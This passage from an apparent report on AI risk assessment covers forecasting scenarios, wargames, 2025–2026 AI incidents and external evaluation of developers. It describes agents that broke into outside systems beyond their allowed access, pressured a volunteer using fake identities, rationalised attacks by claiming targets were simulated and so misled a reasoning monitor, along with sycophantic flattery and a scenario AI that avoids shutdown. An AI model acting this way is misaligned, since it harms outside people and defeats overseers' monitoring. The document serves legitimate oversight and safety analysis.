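|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
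| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI companies lose much of their market value. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little freedom to act, and job losses mostly affect junior staff.

Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI. Attackers generally stay ahead of defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and avoid being shut down.

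AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both middle scenarios. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs.

In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals during training, and it controls critical systems because its developers dismissed safety concerns in a race with China.

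The five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government so that departments can test their own policies against each one, which the office calls stress-testing. The office also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work out the steps that would lead there, and testing plans against sudden shocks, such as discovering that a safety check everyone trusted does not work.

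### What the office had to change after three years

The slowest scenario in the 2023 set, "AI Disappoints", went out of date first. In it, AI in 2030 was only somewhat better than in the early 2020s. The Government Office for Science now considers it unlikely that AI will conclusively disappoint, and even the lowest capability score in the new edition represents AI substantially better than that of 2026. Open Frontier's predecessor, the "AI Wild West", had a capability score of 3. The office lowered the score to 1 because the scenario now counts as a slowdown.

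The job-loss scenario changed too. In the 2023 version the losses came from narrow AI systems, each built for a limited range of work, whereas in the new version general-purpose systems replace office workers. The office also raised the adoption score from 3 to 5, because AI could not displace so many people unless most firms used it.

Safety scores changed the most. In the 2023 set, the scenario with the lowest safety score was about unpredictable open-source models, while the scenario about the most advanced systems scored 4. Take-Off combines the two and scores 1 for safety. The least safe system can now also be the most closely guarded, controlled by a partnership between American companies and the US government.

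The new edition lists developments since 2023. AI had gone from answering questions to working alone for hours, ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025, China had taken the lead in downloadable models, and the United States had shifted its focus from safety to growth. The first set of scenarios already included some of this, such as authoritarian states running their own AI, capable open-source models and general systems spreading quickly through the economy. The main development outside its range was the pace of progress, since by 2026 AI had overtaken the slowest of its five futures four years early. The office had also deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first set, to give policymakers problems to solve. Augmented Growth now fills part of that gap.

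The new edition is already becoming outdated in the same way. In its slow scenarios, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take a person days and can't make breakthroughs on its own. Five months after publication, AI was already completing week-long tasks and had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In the middle scenarios, AI completes month-long tasks by 2030. At the doubling times METR has published, it would reach that level between mid-2027 and early 2028. Slow Burn could still be right about cautious employers and unreliable AI, but it underestimates AI's technical ability.

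### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a narrower set of scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The scenarios cover only how capable AI could become, leaving out jobs and politics except where these affect AI progress. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues reviewed research published up to October 2025 and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. They supplemented this by extrapolating trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, and had a larger expert group review the drafts.

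The scenarios describe AI with nine indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking about its own reasoning, memory and learning, vision, handling objects, and acting as a robot in the real world. Each indicator runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI in late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them.

| Trajectory | Indicator scores in 2030 | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
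|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 or 3 | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | 2 to 4 | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | 3 or 4 | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
| Progress Accelerates | 5, or 4 for the two physical skills | More than a month | Cost of reading DNA, 2000 to 2020 |

The days in the third column are 24 hours long, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. "2 days" means 48 hours of work, or more than a working week, and "24 days" means 576 hours, or more than three working months.

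Each trajectory also has two variants in which some skills lag behind or move ahead of the others. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but AI still can't retain what it learns on the job, which also holds back its social skills and problem solving. This variant is useful to an employer because a system can do well on most tests and still be a poor replacement for someone who learns from experience.

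Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities because they think the evidence can't rule out any of the four trajectories. But they report that the experts' expectations for 2030 matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues, while some experts also considered a halt or superintelligence plausible. Readers will probably give the two middle trajectories more weight as a result, although nobody has said how much more.

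### Whether "Progress Stalls" is still plausible

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the AI of 2030 closely resembles the AI of 2025. Its 4-hour figure for software tasks assumes one more doubling and then no further growth. METR had measured 12 hours by February 2026, when the paper appeared, and about 40 hours by November, so this trajectory is no longer possible for software unless AI gets worse.

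Progress has been faster than in any of the four scenarios. In Progress Continues, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's first measured result in August 2025, it would have reached about 10 hours in November 2026, or 16 hours starting from METR's later, higher figure for the same model. Even under the rule for Progress Accelerates, it would have reached no more than about 22 hours by then.

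Hobbs and colleagues' reasons for expecting a stall also look weaker. They thought that larger models might bring smaller gains and that training in reasoning might not carry over to new kinds of work. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still working.

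Progress could still stall at a higher level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A shortage of chips, power or money could cause this. Progress in software is also a poor guide to progress in physical skills. The length of time a self-driving car could drive without help was doubling only every 20 months. A slow scenario should therefore start from the abilities of late 2026 and assume that robots lag far behind.

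### AI 2027, a single story with dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, took the opposite approach and wrote one story, month by month, in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which companies and countries continue to race and one in which they slow down. They wrote each period in turn until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They said they were aiming for accurate predictions, so they included many figures that readers could check.

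In February 2026, two of AI 2027's five authors graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared how far each quantity had moved with how far it should have moved by then. A pace of 100 percent means progress is on schedule, and 50 percent means it is half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
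|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecast for METR's 80 percent time horizon was harder to grade because the graph published with the story contained an error. Actual progress was 66 percent as fast as the published curve, but 104 percent as fast as a typical run of the underlying model.

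At 65 percent of the story's pace, the 21 months from its publication to the start of 2027 would become about 32 months. The rise from automated programming to superintelligence would then begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

After a preliminary look at data up to July 2026, they raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they included. Part of the rise may come from the choice of measures, because by then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one that had missed by ten points.

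The authors graded their own predictions, although they published every prediction and result in a spreadsheet. For some quantities, such as how much AI speeds up research inside companies, they had to compare their predictions with their own estimates. But progress at three-quarters of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered far too fast.

The grades mostly cover technology and money, which may be the easiest parts of such a scenario to predict. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), held up, including the move from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves, and then to agents. The scenario's forecasts about politics, international relations and culture mostly did not. *AI 2027* may have the same weakness. It has China merging its AI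 projects in mid-2026, but its authors had seen no sign of this by August 2026. The worst ending depends heavily on how governments behave, so good grades on benchmarks and revenue offer little support for it.

### Simulation exercises

In both kinds of scenario, the author decides what everyone does. In a simulation exercise, different people play the companies and governments, each with their own aims and only part of the information. Organisers present a situation, the players choose what to do, and the organisers work out the consequences and start the next round. Armies have long trained officers this way, and Kokotajlo and colleagues used such wargames to prepare *AI 2027*.

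Suppose a government plan requires an AI company to report any dangerous new ability within a day. In an exercise testing the plan, the person playing the company waits for legal advice, the person playing its largest investor asks for a delay, and the minister learns about the problem from a journalist. The exercise shows that the planners had considered the danger but not whether the company would want to report it.

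The best-known published series of simulation exercises on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Players have included people from government, industry and universities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, published in 2024 by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the teams repeatedly made the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

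Researchers had already written about AI races, treaties and the theft of AI models as separate subjects. The games drew attention to how these affect one another. For example, a treaty that limits AI development is less useful if a country that signed it can steal a finished model, or if a crisis gives its leaders a reason to withdraw. An analyst who studies only the treaty can easily miss this, because someone else is responsible for computer security at the company that built the model.

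The evidence from such games is weak in other ways. The facilitators reported patterns from memory rather than results from a controlled comparison. The designers also wrote the rules, so if they believe racing makes AI less safe, racing will probably go badly in the game. Players face no real consequences, so they may take more risks than a president would. Even if 30 of the 43 games had ended in disaster, this would not mean the real chance of disaster is 70 percent. An exercise can still reveal a step that a plan has left out, and the planners can then check whether the gap is real.

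### Scenarios without probabilities and stories without alternatives

Critics of scenario sets object that setting priorities requires some idea of what is likely. Suppose a £2 billion retraining programme would prevent £7 billion of losses in Transformation Economy and none in Slow Burn. If the government skips the programme and Transformation Economy arrives, it is £5 billion worse off than it could have been. If it funds the programme and Slow Burn arrives, it has wasted £2 billion. A planner who wants to avoid the larger regret will fund the programme simply because Transformation Economy is in the set, whether the chance of that scenario is 1 percent or 90 percent. If these are the only two possible futures, the programme is worth its cost on average only when that chance is above about 29 percent.

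Officials may also make these judgments without stating them. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed high AI capability from the start and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It chose these three as the most relevant for testing its policies, but the selection gives no weight to a future in which progress slows.

The Government Office for Science replies that its scenarios are for situations in which even the range of outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities can't remove this kind of uncertainty. It advises departments to look for actions that help in several scenarios. The five scenarios also overlap, and the future could contain parts of each or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not add up to 100 percent. This is a good reason not to give a whole scenario a probability, but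 it is still possible to estimate the chance of one part, such as unemployment above a certain level, which is enough for the retraining decision.

The objection to a single story is that its vivid detail will make readers believe it too much. In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AI to match humans at the time of publication, but that its median dates were somewhat later.

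Their own forecasts are far less certain than the story suggests. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, the point at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August 2026 he had moved it to November 2027, while Lifland's median was January 2030. Lifland gave automated coding a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

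Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and that a concrete story gives critics something to dispute. They offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. The grading supports their argument, because within a year anyone could see that progress was slower than in the story, and by roughly how much. The British scenarios are much harder to check. The office tells departments to ask what they would have to measure to know which future is approaching, but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to them. The OECD's scenarios are easier to check, because their task lengths made it possible to rule out a stall in software within months. A department could make the British scenarios easier to check by giving each one a few dated figures, such as unemployment or the gap between open and closed models at the end of 2027.

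## What incidents revealed that assessments had missed

After an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, assessors can check whether anyone had predicted it and, if so, find out why the prediction didn't prevent it.

### Databases, disclosures and investigations

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, collects news reports that the public submits. Its editors group all the reports on one event, so a widely reported crash counts once. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in the news. Neither can record much that journalists haven't heard about.

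Companies disclose some incidents themselves. They have logs that outsiders lack, but they decide how much to publish. Official investigators can demand evidence, which is how the public learned that Uber's self-driving car had detected the pedestrian it killed. Such investigations are rare, though. Since January 2026 California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law's definition mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach that exposed only statistics would probably not qualify.

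Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. The count depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how often somebody notices and reports the harm, so the increase doesn't mean that AI became 56 percent more dangerous. If use had doubled and people had reported the same share of harms, each use would have been about 22 percent less likely to cause harm.

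Even when the number of uses is known, the incident rate depends on which ones are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. It found four incidents involving seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts had shown enough signs of internet access to need a closer look. In a British government test in July 2026, one of the same models took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would take such actions in ordinary use.

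### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

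Researchers had been measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, since at least 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that none of the company's launch tests measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Users' approval is a poor way to detect flattery because people often like being flattered.

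Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company chose to rely on the good test results instead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. A week after the release it published a detailed account, calling the launch "the wrong call" and promising to add tests for sycophancy. People noticed the fault quickly because anyone with a ChatGPT account could see it.

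### Users who became attached to a chatbot

OpenAI had known for longer about a related danger, that users might form emotional bonds with a model. It warned of this in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, which described testers who had written to the model as if they had already formed such bonds. The MIT repository covers this risk under overreliance and unsafe use.

In March 2025 OpenAI published a trial on emotional reliance, run with the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers had not controlled how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way round. Two months later, in its account of the flattering update, OpenAI acknowledged that this research was not yet part of its launch checks.

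On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within about a day the company promised to restore GPT-4o for paying customers. In October it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, 14 months after it had warned about the risk.

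Attachment is not always harmful, and nobody knows how many of the 1.2 million were worse off because of it. Several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that a relative's relationship with a chatbot contributed to a suicide. The lawsuits may establish what happened to those people, but they can't show how common such harm is.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer research questions from published statistics. One task was to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to the company's explanation, reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figure, so it got into the non-public part of a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and searched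 internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

The MIT repository lists cyberattacks under malicious actors, but nobody involved in this incident was malicious. It also lists AI pursuing its own goals, but this model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it. An assessor could reasonably have put the incident in either category or overlooked it in both.

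By then AISI had reported that AI models could break into simulated company networks. Testers had measured this ability with hacking tasks, but the model in Australia was answering a question about skin medicines. OpenAI had expected it to use public sources, and the model lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI has since restricted its models' network access and expanded its monitoring.

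OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about that incident on 24 July. OpenAI then began reviewing earlier runs and found the activity in Australia.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. OpenAI first told the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that staff checked this inbox only once a day. The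 prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The prime minister made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September, 96 days after it took place, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

The first account was also incomplete. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Later that month, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the breach and its handling, and the statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among what the model had retrieved. A database editor who relied on the email would have recorded the incident as less serious than it was.

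### A government test that reached real people

AISI's own incident happened between 25 and 28 July 2026. Its testers were comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. They had allowed internet access so that the models could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

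AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the behaviour had gone on for up to three days, because the testers had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Staff published a report a week after stopping the runs.

AISI knew that the models could hack, since it was testing that ability, but it had not anticipated that they would use their internet access to target people outside the test. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for weaker models, and it acknowledged that it hadn't revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty instructions can't fully explain what happened, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions.

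One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused material it had left behind. The 10 runs were therefore not 10 independent failures, so a rate estimated from them is more uncertain than a standard formula would indicate. Such interaction between agents is also a multi-agent risk, a category that few published frameworks mention.

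All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts came from hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In one exercise, a model attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026, but nobody noticed it until August, when the company was collecting transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had published milder examples of this behaviour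 before, but they had not led it to expect anything this serious.

### Which kind of miss was commonest

The table gives the main reason for each miss, although some cases had more than one.

| Case | Who noticed | Longest delay before the organisation knew | Main reason for the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Some testers, then users | About 2 days after the full release | A listed risk that nobody tested for |
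| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI's testers | None | A warning that did not lead to a launch test |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days | A known ability in a new setting |
| AISI's test | AISI's security team | 3 days | A known ability in a new setting |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, in later searches | About 7 months | A known ability in a new setting |

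The most common reason assessments missed an incident was that a known ability appeared in a new setting, which happened in three of the five cases. But those three cases are similar. All involved agents with hacking skills and more internet access than they should have had, and all came to light in the same summer. If they are counted as one case, the three reasons are tied at one case each. Five cases are too few to establish a rate anyway, particularly when no one can classify a cause until the company publishes a detailed account.

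No case involved a risk that was absent from the lists, though the Medicare breach came close. This is partly hindsight, because it is easy to find a heading that fits an event after it has happened, and people who compile taxonomies add new risks after incidents. A fairer check would use a list published before the incidents.

### Predictions from 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an attempt to foresee how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI over about the next five years. They gave few dates or probabilities, so nobody can grade their forecasts as precisely as those in *AI 2027*, but later events show which of their concerns came true.

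"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published in 2018, predicted that criminals would use AI to imitate people's voices. In 2019, thieves reportedly used a cloned voice to obtain €220,000 from a British energy company. The paper also predicted fake videos and automated propaganda, both of which are now common. Its prediction that AI would automate hacking took longer to come true. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which it estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. The physical attacks the paper described, such as a cleaning robot carrying a bomb into a ministry, have not become an established form of crime.

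*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grouped threats under digital, physical and political security. Fake sexual images of private individuals did not obviously belong under any of these headings. Yet when the security company Deeptrace surveyed deepfake videos online in 2019, it found that 96 percent were pornographic. An assessor who relied on the three headings could easily have concentrated on fake videos of politicians and missed the people the technology was already harming.

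The researchers also deliberately left out accidents and other unintended harms. Their list therefore did not cover the flattering update, users' attachment to ChatGPT or the agents that broke into websites, since no malicious person caused any of these. It was a good guide to misuse, but an assessor who used it as a general list of AI risks would have missed all five cases.

### Harms that leave little trace

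Small harms are far more frequent than large ones, so they make up most of any record of incidents. An assessor who relied on the record alone would assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible.

The record is also more likely to include harms that set off an alarm. AISI found its incident because data was leaving a machine. The monitoring might have missed an agent that instead sent one polite, misleading email. Gradual harms are even harder to record. For example, a person who has become too dependent on a chatbot may not see it as a problem.

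The incident record also depends on whether companies look for incidents and publish them. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than a competitor that never looks, so comparing their counts would penalise the company that searched.

### Learning from near misses

Assessors can learn something about large harms before one happens by studying events that could have ended much worse. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they corrected the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve failure and operator mistake destroyed much of a reactor core at Three Mile Island. The American nuclear regulator then set up a programme to calculate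 how close such events come to disaster. It calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, given the failures that occurred.

An assessor can do a similar calculation for AI. Suppose a company gives its agents 10,000 tasks a year. Its assessor guesses that one task in 10,000 will lead an agent to attack an outside system, that safeguards will stop nine attacks in ten, and that each successful attack will cost $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year.

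An agent then attacks a supplier's website, and an employee stops it. The company loses nothing, but when it replays the task 100 times in a simulation, the agent attacks in 40 runs. If one task in 200 is similar, the company should expect about 20 attacks and a loss of $2 million a year from these tasks alone. The employee's success is only weak evidence that safeguards stop nine attacks in ten. If the assessor had thought it equally likely that they stop only half, one success would raise the probability of the nine-in-ten rate from 50 percent to only 64 percent.

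Anthropic ran replays of this kind. In one of its incidents, a model broke into outside accounts and then stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on with the attack, so the original outcome alone might have given false confidence that the model would stop. In a simulated version of another incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models.

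These percentages matter even though they come from simulations and the models may behave differently when the target is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and found that the model often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

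Replays can also correct estimates of how well safeguards work. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. A risk estimate that treated the two mistakes as independent would therefore have understated the chance of both happening together.

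## Who should carry out the assessments

Only Anthropic could replay its incidents, because only it had the models and the full transcripts. But it had overlooked one of them for about seven months. Developers have the best evidence about their own systems and often the most to lose from examining it closely, so the choice of assessor affects which problems are found.

### What an assessor needs

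Assessors need access to a system and to the records of how its developer trained and used it. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it could send the model tasks but saw almost nothing of the model's training or its use inside Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's ability. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on a little information from Anthropic.

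Access is of little use to assessors who lack technical skill. A skilled assessor knows that a low score may come from a tight token limit, or that a model may be behaving well because it has detected that it is being tested. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

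Independence means that assessors lose nothing by reporting bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists some conditions for this, such as holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Financial ties are the easiest to check, but an evaluator that takes no payment still needs the company's permission to evaluate it again, and that dependence alone could make it more lenient.

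The remaining two requirements are authority and public legitimacy. Authority lets an assessor demand documents or stop a release, rather than only give advice. Legitimacy means that the people affected accept the assessor's right to decide. Assessors need a great deal of it to decide that a 1 percent chance of disaster is acceptable, but little to report whether a model broke into a network, because that is a matter of fact.

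### What developers report and what they leave out

Developers can observe a model throughout its training and act on a bad result the same day. No outsider could have ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to slow their training after the incidents of 2026, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both reported slowing some of it to improve safety.

Some facts can come only from developers. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 183 later evaluations, on subjects including bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Academics, non-profits and other outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more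 broadly and more rigorously, but they couldn't find out where training data came from, what the training cost or how the company treated its content moderators. In interviews, developers said they often gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a release report has to cover a whole model while an academic paper on bias can cover only bias. But this difference in scope doesn't explain why the developers' coverage shrank. The study also concerns social impacts, so it can't show who is better at testing for hacking or biological weapons.

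Developers sometimes publish embarrassing facts about dangerous abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such disclosure, in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For 11 months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, but they did not hear of it until about four months after the gap ended.

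The main objection to self-assessment is the conflict of interest, but even honest staff can fool themselves. If they believe a safeguard works, they may design tests that it passes. OpenAI says it brings in outside testers partly to protect against "self-confirmation". Bot Mutiny reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, and found several. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the repairs.

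### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

Many of the problems were with a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of ten people, that mistake would change the result by ten percentage points. METR added that the argument overlooked AI that speeds up research considerably without fully automating it.

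METR still agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had reported the model automating such a field. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) records that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and systems. Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

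The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that progress had become 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

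The difference in wording matters because the estimate was so close to the threshold of two. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower, the chance that the true value exceeds two is only slightly below one half, unless the estimate is extremely precise. The chance is smaller if the estimate probably errs on the high side, as Anthropic believed. But readers of the public version had no reason to think the estimate was close to the threshold.

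METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and did not concede that the July models had crossed the threshold.

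METR's review came 113 days after the period it covered ended. By METR's latest measurement, the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every 110 days. A review that takes this long can correct the record but comes too late to influence how the company uses those models internally.

### What METR could see and publish

The November review was part of the same eleven-week investigation that estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and the dates when models became available to most staff. Those dates were useful because a model can start helping researchers long before the public hears of it. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to use the unreleased models.

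Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Bot Mutiny's account also says that METR disclosed two problems. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

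Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outside forecasters would need this kind of information to project the next five years. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

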